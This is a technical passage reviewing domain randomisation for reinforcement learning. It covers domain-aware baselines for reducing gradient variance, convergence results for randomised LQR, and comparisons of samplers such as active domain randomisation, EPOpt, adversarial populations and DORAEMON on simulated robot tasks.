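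| Domain | Action | Return | Gradient with no baseline | Gradient with baselines of +10 (A) and −10 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | better | 10.5 | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| A | worse | 9.5 | −4.75 | 0.25 |
| B | better | −9.5 | −4.75 | 0.25 |
| B | worse | −10.5 | 5.25 | 0.25 |

The mean gradient is 0.25 in both columns. With no baseline, the single-episode estimate has a variance of 25, and half of the samples push the policy towards the worse action. Reducing the standard error to half the mean gradient takes 1,600 episodes. With one baseline per domain, the variance is 0, so one episode is enough. An ordinary critic that does not receive the domain as input doesn't help here, because the average return over both domains is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing.

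All of the variance in this example is within domains, even though the gap of 20 between the domains' returns causes it. The policy should do the same thing in both domains.

If the returns in domain B are swapped, so that the other action is better there, the same two baselines make every sample from A give 0.25 and every sample from B give −0.25. The mean is 0 and the variance is 0.0625, all of it between domains, so no baseline can remove it.

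A policy's returns can also differ widely between domains when gradient variance is low. In the version where the domains agree, training leads to a policy that earns 10.5 in A and −9.5 in B. Nothing is wrong with this policy, but its returns have a large variance across domains, which is the quantity that Slaoui and colleagues bound for visual randomisation.

### Baselines that take the domain into account

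The idea of using such a baseline came from *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018), which studied tasks where an outside input, such as wind or incoming work, affects the results but does not respond to the policy. Domain randomisation is the special case where this input is a list of physical parameters that stay constant throughout each episode.

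In Mao and colleagues' simplest task, a policy sends each job in a stream of randomly sized jobs to one of two servers. The best rule is to pick the shorter queue. But if a burst of large jobs arrives just after a good decision, the return is poor, and a standard critic attributes the poor return to the decision. The researchers gave the baseline the whole sequence of future arrivals, which is available in a simulator. The gradient variance fell by a factor of 50, and the reward in testing rose by 33%.

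They also derived the baseline that minimises the variance. Written for domains, with $Q(s,a,\xi)$ as the expected return after action $a$, it is

$$b^*(s,\xi)=\frac{\mathbb E_{a}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\rVert^2\,Q(s,a,\xi)\big]}{\mathbb E_{a}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\rVert^2\big]}.$$

The optimal baseline is an average of the returns that gives more weight to actions with large scores, which tend to be the rare ones. If the policy in the example picks the better action 90% of the time, its average return in domain A is 10.4, but the optimal baseline is 9.6. Using the average as the baseline leaves a variance of 0.0576 in that domain, while using the optimum leaves none. However, *Variance Reduction For Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* reports that the ordinary expected return typically reduces variance about as well as the optimum, although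 it can do arbitrarily worse in some cases. Mao and colleagues used the expected return.

Learning such a baseline is harder than defining it. Mao and colleagues tried a recurrent critic that read the input sequence, but it gave no significant improvement. Repeating the same input over several episodes worked. In one version, they fixed ten input sequences and trained a separate critic for each, alongside a single policy. In the other, they trained a general critic that adapts to a new sequence after a few episodes. They adapted it on half of the episodes to compute the baseline for the other half, then swapped the halves, so that no episode's baseline came from a critic just fitted to that episode.

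They tested both on three simulated robots: a walker in changing wind, a cheetah running over floating tiles, and an arm following a moving target. On input sequences not used in training, policies trained with the new baselines earned 25% to 200% more reward than those trained with a standard critic. The adapting critic led to higher final reward than the ten separate ones.

*Variance Reduced Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning With Policy Gradient* (2024) derives the optimal baseline for domain randomisation, which depends on both state and environment, and proves that it reduces variance further than a constant baseline or one that depends only on the state. Because a separate baseline for every environment is impractical when the parameters are continuous, the method divides the range of environments into groups and estimates one baseline per group. This still guarantees lower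 variance and faster convergence than a baseline that ignores the environment. On six robot control tasks with randomised dynamics, training converged faster and more stably, and the final policies were consistently better.

A few groups may be enough. In the two-action example, a baseline that is wrong by $e$ adds $e^2/4$ to the variance. Suppose there are many domains, with average returns spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the designer sorts them by return into $k$ groups of equal width. The remaining variance is then about $8.3/k^2$, which is 8.3 for one group, 0.33 for five and 0.08 for ten. Each group also has only $1/k$ of the data for estimating its baseline, so there is little point in using very many. (A real designer has to group by parameters such as mass, which may predict the return less neatly.)

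Many current systems skip the grouping and give the critic the simulator's parameters. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) does this with PPO to stabilise training. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) gives its critic the simulator's true state, while the policy gets only what the real robot can observe. The robot does not need the critic after training, so it can be deployed without the extra information.

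Some caution about gains like these is warranted. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) examined baselines that depend on the action as well as the state, which several papers had credited with large reductions in variance. In common benchmarks, the learned versions did not reduce variance compared with an ordinary critic, and the reported gains came from implementation details. A better final policy is therefore weak evidence that lower variance was the reason, though this result does not count directly against baselines that depend on the domain. Mao and colleagues' measurement on the servers is stronger evidence because they recorded the variance itself.

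### What variance does not explain

Two baselines can give the same expected gradient and still lead training along very different paths, because each step is sampled and changes which actions the algorithm samples next. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies this for one policy that trains in several environments at once.

One of their examples has three actions and two equally likely environments. The actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in the easy environment and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the hard one, so the same action is best in both. The policy initially chooses the three actions with almost equal probability, so its average return is about 0.90 in the easy environment and 0.20 in the hard one. A critic shared between the environments predicts the mean of these, 0.55. All three actions earn more than this in the easy environment and less in the hard one, so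 the algorithm reinforces even the worst action in the easy environment and discourages even the best in the hard one. A critic that receives the environment as an input avoids both errors.

Liu and colleagues prove that in this kind of problem, training eventually settles on the best action whether it uses a shared baseline, a separate baseline for each environment, or no baseline. The choice affects how long training takes and how often the policy moves away from the best action along the way. After 100 updates, the results of the three options still differed widely.

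On larger tasks, they then simply gave the critic an arbitrary label for the current environment. On a simulated two-legged walker, the average return on new terrain rose from 90.7 with a shared critic to 155.6 or 190.4, depending on how the critic used the label. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels, the normalised return on unseen levels rose by 21.2% or 40.8%. These are large gains for a change that does not modify the policy network. However, the label both reduces variance and corrects the direction of individual updates, so the benchmark results cannot show which effect mattered more.

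Low variance can even be harmful. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) reports experiments on a three-action problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, in which the policy initially picks the worst action nearly 90% of the time. With the baseline that minimises variance, some training runs settled permanently on an inferior action. With the expected return as the baseline, none of the plotted runs did.

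### When gradient training provably works

Firm guarantees about where training ends up are possible for the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), but deep networks are too complicated for them. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) supplied the convergence proof that their earlier work on sample efficiency lacked. Their algorithm draws $M$ systems once, then repeatedly computes the exact gradient for each from its matrices and steps along the average.

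Training could stop at a flat point of the average cost that is not its minimum. Fujinami and colleagues rule this out if the systems are similar enough and the first controller stabilises all of them at a cost within a factor of 8 of the optimum. To find such a controller, they begin by discounting future costs so heavily that even doing nothing is acceptable, then reduce the discounting in stages and improve the controller at each stage. The result is the best controller for the $M$ sampled systems. The bound on its extra cost across the full distribution shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$.

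"Similar enough" is a very strict condition here. For any two systems in the distribution, the matrices must satisfy

$$\big\lVert[A_1\;\,B_1]-[A_2\;\,B_2]\big\rVert\;\le\;\frac{1}{500{,}000\;\tau_B\,\operatorname{tr}(P)^{11/2}},$$

where $\tau_B$ is at least 1 and grows with the size of $B$, and $P$ is the matrix that gives the optimal cost. Since $\operatorname{tr}(P)$ is also at least 1, the matrices can never differ by more than two millionths.

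Fujinami and colleagues' experiments go far outside this limit. They balanced a pendulum whose mass and length each varied between 0.75 and 1.25, which makes the matrices differ by up to about 0.056, or 28,000 times the most that the theorem could allow. Training still converged. In their experiments, differences between systems prevented convergence only when no single controller could stabilise all of them. The theorem therefore proves that gradient training can work, but its limit is almost no guide to how wide the ranges can be in practice.

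Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, analysed a version closer to normal practice, which draws new systems at every step. Since each system's gradient is still exact, there is no within-domain noise, and the only randomness left is disagreement between the sampled systems. To keep the gradient error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ at a given step, it is enough to draw

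$$M\;\ge\;\frac{4\,(\sigma^2+\bar G\varepsilon/3)}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2(n_xn_u+1)}{\delta}$$

systems. Here $\sigma^2$ bounds the between-domain variance, $\bar G$ is the largest deviation of any one system's gradient from the average, and $n_x$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of state variables and control inputs. Twice the disagreement therefore needs about twice as many systems per step, and twice the accuracy needs about four times as many. This theorem also requires the systems to be nearly identical, and it guarantees a controller close to the optimum but no further progress after that.

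Nguyen-Le and Matni compared drawing eight new systems at each step with reusing the same eight, on a cart-pole whose pole length varied from 0.2 to 0.8 metres. Over 1,000 independent runs, drawing new systems gave lower costs and more consistent controllers, but took 22% more computing time.

In this result, lower gradient variance came with higher variance across seeds, which counts against the simple explanation that noisy gradients produce variable policies. With eight fixed systems, the gradient has no noise, but every run optimises for a different set of eight and ends up with a different controller. Resampling the systems makes each step noisier but the final controllers more alike.

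### More samples reduce noise but not conflict

Suppose that each update uses $m$ independently drawn domains, with $n$ episodes in each. The variance of the averaged gradient is

$$\frac1m\operatorname{Var}_\xi\big(\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\xi)\big)+\frac1{mn}\,\mathbb E_\xi\big[\operatorname{Var}(\hat g\mid\xi)\big].$$

Running more episodes in the same domains reduces only the within-domain noise, while sampling more domains also reduces the between-domain noise. With enough domains, the estimate of the average return's gradient can be as accurate as needed. But even a perfect estimate cannot produce a policy that suits all the domains if no such policy exists.

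In the version of the two-action example where the domains disagree, both actions have an average return of exactly 0. The true gradient is therefore 0 for every policy, and running more episodes would only bring the estimated gradient closer to 0. Any policy that cannot tell the domains apart earns 0.5 less on average than one that can.

The conflict can be much worse than this. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give the example

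$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t,\qquad a=1.1\ \text{or}\ -1.1.$$

A controller $u_t=kx_t$ stabilises the system only if $|a+k|<1$. With $a=1.1$ this requires $k$ to be between −2.1 and −0.1, and with $a=-1.1$ it requires $k$ to be between 0.1 and 2.1. No value satisfies both, so every controller of this form fails to stabilise at least one of the two systems, however many samples are used to choose $k$.

One step of memory is enough to solve the problem. The controller $u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}$ stabilises both systems, and the state eventually shrinks by about 15% per step. On a pendulum with much wider ranges, where mass and length varied from 0.5 to 5, Fujinami and colleagues lengthened the controller's memory until training succeeded, which required the five most recent states. They also proved convergence for controllers with memory, but the proof permits less difference between systems as the memory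 gets longer, although memory lets the controller cope with larger differences. Even with memory, no linear controller stabilises both systems if the sign of the control input's effect is unknown, as in $x_{t+1}=x_t+bu_t$ with $b=\pm1.1$.

A poor final policy can have causes other than noisy gradients. Noise can be the cause if training stops before it averages out, or if an early run of unlucky samples commits the policy to a bad action. In those cases, larger batches, longer training or a critic with more input information should help. If they do not, training a second policy that receives the domain's parameters as input can help identify the cause. If the second policy does much better with the same amount of training, the original probably lacked information, and the remedy is to add memory, narrow the randomisation ranges, or use separate workers for separate domains.

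## Simulation experiments: uniform sampling against other ways of choosing environments

The claim that uniform randomisation yields poor, inconsistent policies is usually based on experiments by Mehta and colleagues. They kept the parameter ranges fixed and changed how they sampled environments from them. Other researchers have since changed the training objective or widened the ranges as the policy improves.

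These experiments can help show whether a policy is cautious or uneven because the policy with the best average return is itself like that, or because training failed to find that policy. Uniform randomisation trains a policy to maximise the average return over its range of environments. If another method achieves a higher average over the same range, uniform training did not reach its own optimum, and the choice of objective cannot explain the difference.

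### The lunar lander

Mehta and colleagues' simplest task is to land a spacecraft softly in a marked zone. It has one randomised parameter, the strength of the main engine, which is 13 by default. Weaker engines make landing harder, and strengths below about 7.5 make it impossible.

Mehta and colleagues trained one group of policies only at an engine strength of 13, a second on strengths drawn uniformly from 8 to 20, and a third on strengths drawn uniformly from 8 to 11. They called the third group the oracle because choosing its range required knowing beforehand which engines were difficult. They tested every group on strengths from 8 to 20.

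All the policies solved the task at engine strengths above 12. At the weak end, the policies trained at 13 and those trained on the full range both failed, while the oracle did well. Training on weak engines was enough to handle strong ones, so under uniform sampling from 8 to 20, the policy learned little from three quarters of its episodes. By the check above, this is a failure of training, because a policy with a better average over the full range existed and uniform sampling did not find it.

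### How active domain randomisation picks environments

With more parameters, nobody knows in advance which settings are difficult. Active domain randomisation tries to learn this during training:

1. Keep one reference environment with the default parameters.
2. Have a group of small auxiliary policies, called particles, each propose parameter settings. (There were 10 particles for the lander and 15 for the other tasks.)
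3. Run the main policy for an episode in each proposed environment, and for a matching episode in the reference environment.
4. Pass the recorded episodes to a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a record came from a randomised environment or the reference one.
5. Reward each particle with $\log D(\text{randomised}\mid\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the record and $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability.
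6. Update the main policy on the randomised episodes only, the particles on their rewards, and the discriminator on both kinds of episode. Then repeat.

A particle receives a higher reward for proposing environments where the policy behaves recognisably differently from how it behaves in the default environment. For example, a lander that crashes with a weak engine leaves a very different record from one that lands. As the policy learns to handle an environment, the records become more alike, the reward falls, and the particles move to other environments. The update rule also pushes particles apart, so they do not all propose the same environment.

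On the lander, the particles sampled almost uniformly for the first 650,000 of a million steps. They then concentrated on strong engines, which the policy was still handling badly, and after about 800,000 steps they moved to weak ones.

However, the discriminator can tell environments apart even when they are no harder for the policy. It reads states, actions and next states, so it can detect a heavier puck even if the policy pushes it perfectly. Some differences also never go away. When Mehta and colleagues first used an engine-strength range of 6 to 20, the particles kept proposing engines too weak to land with, and the main policy degenerated. Raising the lower limit to 8 fixed this. They reasonably count it as an advantage that the method exposes badly chosen ranges, but the designer still has to notice the problem. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic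 Skills* makes the same criticism more generally, noting that adversarial sampling usually assumes that every environment in the range is solvable.

### The robot arms

In the next task, a simulated arm with three joints pushes a puck to a target, and the puck's friction and damping vary randomly between 0.67 and 1 times their defaults. The task is harder when both values are low, because the puck keeps sliding after contact, and only about a quarter of the training environments were like this. Mehta and colleagues tested the policies at lower values, from 0.5 to 0.67 times the defaults. Compared with uniform sampling, active domain randomisation chose the most slippery training environments more often and performed better in all but one of the test regions.

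In the third task, an arm must touch a goal. The task has eight parameters, two for each of the arm's joints. In the test environment, the joints were so weak that gravity could pull the arm into a position it could not leave. The theory excludes unrecoverable mistakes of this kind.

The learning curves on these hard test environments are the main evidence for instability. On the pushing task, policies trained with uniform sampling improved and then got worse again. Mehta and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites earlier learning. Policies trained with active domain randomisation dipped less and recovered. On the eight-parameter task, results under uniform sampling varied widely, which they also attribute to forgetting.

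"Active Domain Randomization" also tested the final policies on a small real arm without further training, changing the motor torque for reaching and the friction of the puck for pushing. In each setting, five policies per method each attempted 25 random goals, for a total of 125 trials per method. Overall, active domain randomisation did as well as uniform sampling or better, and its results varied less.

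### Was uniform sampling the cause?

The best reason for doubt is that the oracle also sampled uniformly, from 8 to 11 instead of 8 to 20, and performed very well. So the lander test shows that the placement of training episodes matters, and uniform sampling is a problem only if it puts too few of them where practice is needed. A uniform run over the full range, four times as long, would have included as many weak-engine episodes as the oracle's run, but that comparison is missing.

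Compared with uniform sampling, active domain randomisation samples hard environments more often and changes the mix of environments during training. Its particles also move in small steps, so consecutive proposals resemble each other. Any of these three differences could reduce forgetting. Each randomised episode also needs a reference episode, which roughly doubles the amount of simulation.

Mehta and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of the sampler. They kept the trained particles and discriminator but restarted training with an untrained lander policy. The new policy generalised even better than the first, which suggests that the learned choice of environments is useful in itself, but it learned the default environment more slowly.

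The evidence about variance is weaker than the evidence about average performance, because each result comes from only five trained policies, however many trials were run. If results are roughly normally distributed, one standard deviation estimated from five runs must be about three times another such estimate for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Testing each policy on more goals does not solve this problem, because it adds no information about how training runs differ.

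The curves that show forgetting also come from environments outside the training range, where a policy can get worse while still improving on the average that training maximises. Every policy used the same learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), and the same training settings. The experiments are good evidence that extra practice in hard environments helped DDPG on hard tests, but they do not establish that uniform sampling generally causes high variance.

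### A clearer failure, and a remedy based on adversaries

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found a cleaner example with PPO and ten seeds. They randomised body mass and friction on three simulated robots, then tested on a grid of values from the same ranges. They also trained policies against adversaries, which are networks that add disturbances to the policy's actions and earn reward when the policy does badly. These were the average returns:

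| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 1,182 | 5,659 | 6,336 |
| Uniform randomisation | 2,662 | 3,864 | 6,743 |
| One adversary | 1,094 | 5,593 | 6,349 |
| Three adversaries | 2,039 | 5,912 | 6,432 |
| Five adversaries | 2,021 | 6,323 | 6,438 |

Uniform randomisation was the best method on two of the robots. On Half-Cheetah, it did about a third worse than no randomisation when tested in the environments used to train it.

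Vinitsky and colleagues first suggest that the averaging objective is responsible, because the policy did well at low friction at the expense of the rest of the range. But a policy that averages 3,864 scores worse on that objective than one that averages 5,659 (discounting aside), so the optimisation must have gone wrong. They conclude that this failure was at least part of the cause. When they changed the friction range from 0.1 to 0.9 times the default to 0.5 to 1.5 times, uniform randomisation became the most robust method on this robot too.

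The adversaries avoid the need to choose such a range, but a single adversary does not work well. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a robot walking east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops. With several adversaries, one picked at random for each episode, the robot has to cope with wind from either side.

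Swapping adversaries between training runs confirmed the problem. Policies trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other seeds, while policies trained against three still did well after the swap. On Hopper, however, performance in unfamiliar test environments peaked at about three adversaries, possibly because adding more left each with less data to learn from.

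Each adversary could push with at most a quarter of the policy's maximum action, and such pushes cannot reproduce the effect of every change in mass or friction. On Hopper and Ant, where the designer had chosen workable ranges, direct randomisation still did better.

### Training on the worst fraction

Choosing harder environments implicitly changes the objective. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, changed it explicitly. Their method maximises the average return over only the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of domains:

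$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_\xi\big[J(\theta,\xi)\ \big|\ J(\theta,\xi)\le y_\epsilon(\theta)\big],$$

where $y_\epsilon(\theta)$ is the return that a fraction $\epsilon$ of domains fall at or below. This is the conditional value at risk, a measure borrowed from finance. With $\epsilon=1$ it is ordinary domain randomisation, and as $\epsilon$ approaches 0 it becomes training for the single worst domain.

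At each iteration, the algorithm draws 240 domains, runs one episode in each, keeps the fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes with the lowest returns, and updates the policy only on those. Because each domain gets only one episode, an unlucky run in an easy domain can count as a hard case. Starting with a small $\epsilon$ also made learning unstable, since the policy received mostly examples of what to avoid. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used $\epsilon=1$ for the first 100 iterations and the smaller value for the next 100.

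They tested this on a simulated one-legged hopper with varying mass, friction, damping and inertia:

| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single nominal model | 1,710 | 1,140 | 414 | 1,323 | 3,272 |
| $\epsilon=1$ | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,354 | 3,461 | 3,604 |
| $\epsilon=0.5$ | 3,122 | 1,009 | 1,196 | 3,430 | 3,567 |
| $\epsilon=0.2$ | 3,097 | 665 | 1,833 | 3,362 | 3,483 |
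| $\epsilon=0.1$ | 3,063 | 579 | 2,848 | 3,286 | 3,396 |
| $\epsilon=0.05$ | 2,889 | 502 | 2,633 | 2,939 | 3,083 |

Most of the gain in average return came from randomising at all. Going from $\epsilon=1$ to $\epsilon=0.1$ then lowered both the mean and the median by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Here, conservatism reduced across-domain variance with only a small loss in average return.

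At $\epsilon=0.05$, the median falls by another 11%, and even the 10th percentile is lower. Each update uses only 12 of the 240 episodes, so the gradient is probably noisier. A more cautious objective can therefore produce a policy that performs worse in both good and bad conditions.

The performance lost by using the worst-fraction objective depends on the task. In the earlier speed-and-grip example with a crash penalty of 0.5, plain averaging led to speed 2, but the worst-fraction objective leads to speed 1 when $\epsilon$ is below 5/6. The robot then halves its speed on two floors out of three to avoid a small loss on the other. The hopper lost much less performance because its safer gaits were nearly as fast.

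### Raising the average and the worst case together

Discarding every good episode seems wasteful, and Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid it in *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*. They start from a lower bound on the return in the worst domain, which equals the average return minus a penalty for how much the worst domain's physics differ from those of the other sampled domains and a penalty for how far the policy moves in a single update. Raising the average return therefore also raises this bound, provided training uses domains similar enough to the worst one.

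This leads to a rule for choosing training data. At each iteration the algorithm samples 100 domains, finds the worst one $\xi_w$, and keeps a domain $\xi$ if

$$\hat J(\theta,\xi)-\kappa\,\lVert \xi-\xi_w\rVert\ \ge\ \hat J(\theta,\xi_w).$$

Here $\hat J$ is the measured return, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly distance counts. The rule keeps domains that are close to the worst one and distant domains where the policy already does well. It drops those that are distant and only slightly better than the worst. (In the experiments, a domain had to pass a comparison with the whole worst tenth, because a single worst domain did not represent all the places where the policy failed.)

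Jiang and colleagues prove that the worst-case return never falls from one iteration to the next, assuming that the worst domains at successive iterations have similar returns. The proof does not cover the version they tested, which replaces the theoretical penalty with the adjustable $\kappa$. They made this change because, they note, the theoretical penalty would leave very little data to train on. With $\gamma=0.99$, that penalty is 19,800 times the maximum reward times the difference in physics (a number between 0 and 1), so a difference of 0.0051 would already outweigh the largest possible return.

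They compared their method with uniform randomisation and with their own version of EPOpt, which trained purely on the worst tenth. Each cell gives the average return, then the average over the worst tenth of domains, across four seeds:

| Task | Uniform | Worst tenth only | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,305 / 1,705 | 1,213 / 1,069 | 2,065 / 1,878 |
| Hopper | 2,250 / 1,254 | 1,903 / 1,440 | 2,257 / 2,048 |
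| Half-Cheetah | 2,970 / 1,883 | 1,810 / 1,279 | 2,537 / 2,167 |
| Inverted pendulum | 907 / 239 | 843 / 332 | 929 / 351 |
| Double pendulum | 8,253 / 1,355 | 9,222 / 5,450 | 9,185 / 5,137 |
| Cart-pole | 996 / 962 | 895 / 791 | 999 / 988 |

On Walker2d and Half-Cheetah, Jiang and colleagues' method lowered the average by about 10% and 15% compared with uniform randomisation, and raised the worst tenth by about the same percentages. On the other four tasks it matched or beat uniform randomisation on both measures, most clearly on the double pendulum, where the average rose by 11% and the worst tenth nearly quadrupled. Since uniform randomisation directly maximises the average, the higher average is another sign that it had not found the best policy for its own objective.

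On Walker2d, Half-Cheetah and cart-pole, policies trained on the worst tenth alone performed worse in the worst tenth than policies trained with uniform randomisation. This conflicts with the good results that Rajeswaran and colleagues reported. The reason may be that these experiments skipped the warm-up on all domains, and Rajeswaran and colleagues found training unstable without it. The tasks, simulator and learning algorithm also differed, so the results are better evidence of how fragile worst-case training can be than of which objective is better.

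### Widening the range as the policy improves

Another approach keeps averaging but starts with a narrow range and widens it, in the simplest version on a fixed schedule. On a cart-pole, Xu and Tran widened the range of four parameters from zero to ±10% over 500 episodes. Reward rose faster than when training used the full range from the start, although the early episodes were also easier.

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, let the policy's success set the pace. Their method, DORAEMON, solves

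$$\max_{\theta,\,p}\ \mathcal H(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{success}\mid\theta,p)\ge\alpha.$$

$\mathcal H(p)$ is the entropy of the distribution over domains, a measure of spread that is largest when every setting in the allowed range is equally likely. Training begins with a distribution tightly centred on the middle of the range. After each batch of episodes, the method uses that batch to estimate how often the policy would succeed under a slightly wider distribution, then widens the distribution as far as the constraint allows. A second constraint limits the change at each step. If success has fallen below $\alpha$, the method first looks for a nearby distribution with a higher success rate.

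Tiboni and colleagues compared DORAEMON with uniform randomisation over the full range on six simulated tasks, with ten seeds each. DORAEMON succeeded across more of that range on every task, even where its distribution also ended up uniform over the full range. In those cases, the difference came from the order in which the policy met the domains. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ worked better than 0.9, which kept the distribution too narrow.

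The gap was largest on a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a box with an unknown centre of mass and 17 parameters vary. Tested over the full range in simulation, DORAEMON succeeded in 67% of attempts. LSDR, which also learns a distribution, succeeded in 38%, and automatic domain randomisation, which widens each parameter's limits separately, succeeded in 30%. Policies trained without randomisation succeeded in 15%, and those trained with uniform sampling over the full range succeeded in 0.02%. On the real arm, DORAEMON succeeded in 18 of 30 pushes, compared with 14 for LSDR, 8 for automatic domain randomisation, 4 for no randomisation and none for uniform randomisation.

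All ten uniformly trained policies failed to learn anything useful, and the robot barely completed any pushes. The range was too wide for them to learn the task from scratch. Overcaution doesn't explain the failure, because DORAEMON shows that a much better policy existed for the same range.

Success-based widening can also lower a policy's return. On the six benchmark tasks, Tiboni and colleagues defined success as reaching roughly 80% of the return that a policy earns when trained and tested on the default settings. Once a policy clears that threshold, the method can keep widening the distribution even if return falls. In their tests on Hopper, return fell as far as each threshold allowed. When defining success, the designer therefore has to choose how much caution to accept.

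Performance also fell as training went on in two of the six tasks, probably because the distribution had reached very hard or impossible settings. Tiboni and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the best policy found during training. They also gave the policy its five most recent states and actions, and gave the critic the true parameters. In a separate comparison, this kind of memory, which the theory supports, clearly helped only when the critic had the parameters, and sometimes hurt training when the critic lacked them.

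*Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* learns a more flexible distribution over environment parameters, which can split into separate regions or follow relationships between parameters. The training objective rewards high return and a widely spread distribution, and penalises sudden changes to the distribution. Over five seeds, the method produced policies that cleared a set performance threshold in more of the parameter range than fixed or other learned distributions did. Some of the test tasks were unsolvable in the middle of the range, which put methods that start there at a disadvantage.

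### Finding hard environments without wasting episodes

Worst-fraction training needs many episodes to find out which domains are hard. With $\epsilon=0.1$, EPOpt runs 240 episodes and discards 216. In *Fast and Robust*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead train a model to predict the policy's return from a domain's parameters. The model can rank up to 64 times as many candidate domains as the policy will train on, with no extra simulation.

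Choosing only the domains with the worst predicted performance tends to select near-copies. Qu and colleagues therefore add a term that favours variety, much as Mehta and colleagues' particles push each other apart. They also draw one plausible set of predictions at random each time, so that domains with uncertain predictions are sometimes chosen. On standard randomised tasks, their method was more robust than earlier samplers and sometimes learned faster.

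A low return can still mean that a domain is impossible. Regret avoids this confusion because it is the best return any policy could earn in the domain minus the current policy's return. A lander whose engine is too weak to land therefore has a regret of zero. Minimising the largest regret can also lead to less caution than maximising the worst-case return. In the speed-and-grip example with a crash penalty of 0.5, speed 1 has the best worst-case return, but its largest regret is 2, on the floor with the most grip, while the largest regret for speed 2 is 1.5.

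Calculating regret requires the best policy for each domain, which is usually unknown, so methods have to estimate regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) found that current estimates do not reliably identify the most difficult environments, and that a new estimate improved every method tested.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses a simpler score for tasks that end in success or failure. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the score is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=0.5$ and zero for domains that the policy always or never solves. This score also has a flaw, because a domain where success depends on a coin toss would keep the highest score forever, although the policy has nothing to learn there.

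### Three learning algorithms under the same randomisation

Mehta and colleagues used only DDPG, so their results could partly reflect that algorithm. Hamed and colleagues' comparison on 18 tasks is relevant here because it included three very different algorithms. PPO learns only from episodes collected with its current policy, soft actor-critic (SAC) also reuses old episodes, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the environment and plans with it.

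With randomisation, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 each improved on some tasks and got worse on others. SAC, for instance, improved substantially on two tasks with a simulated walker. There was no sign that SAC or TD-MPC2 copes worse with randomisation than PPO, the usual choice for training robots in simulation.

PPO's popularity may have more to do with speed. It generally needed more simulated experience than SAC and TD-MPC2, but it ran 2,048 environments in parallel and often reached a good policy in less wall-clock time. Those two used their standard setups, with one environment at a time, so the comparison reflects common practice more than the algorithms' limits.

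Hamed and colleagues used uniform sampling throughout, so they did not test whether a different sampler would have helped some algorithms more than others. Because their transfer results come only from the best runs, they also did not test the complaint about variance across seeds.

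## Simulation experiments: penalising sensitivity to appearance

When only the appearance of an environment varies, the designer knows that two pictures of the same state call for the same action. The averaging objective used in visual randomisation doesn't include this knowledge, so the algorithm has to learn it from rewards. Slaoui and colleagues instead build it into training by penalising the network for responding differently to the same scene in other colours, while the policy acts in a single version of the environment. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the same distinction for data augmentation. Implicit regularisation trains on altered images, while explicit regularisation adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

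### How much return a change of colour can cost

Let $\phi$ be a visual change that turns a picture $s$ into a recoloured picture $\phi(s)$. Slaoui and colleagues measure a policy's sensitivity to such changes by its Lipschitz constant:

$$K_\pi=\sup_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\ \sup_{s}\ \frac{D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\phi_1(s)),\ \pi(\cdot\mid\phi_2(s))\big)}{|\phi_1(s)-\phi_2(s)|}.$$

The numerator is the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities for the two pictures. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if no action has a positive probability for both pictures. The denominator is the distance between the pictures. $K_\pi$ is therefore the largest change in behaviour per unit of change in the picture, over all states and all pairs of visual changes.

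Suppose that every reward lies between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, and let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the policy's expected returns under $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. Then

$$|\eta_1-\eta_2|\ \le\ 2r_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\min\big(1,(t+1)\delta\big)\ \le\ \frac{2r_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \delta=K_\pi\lVert\phi_1-\phi_2\rVert_\infty,$$

where $\lVert\phi_1-\phi_2\rVert_\infty$ is the largest distance between the two pictures of any one state. By the definition of $K_\pi$, the action probabilities in any state differ by at most $\delta$. The proof follows how this difference builds up over an episode:

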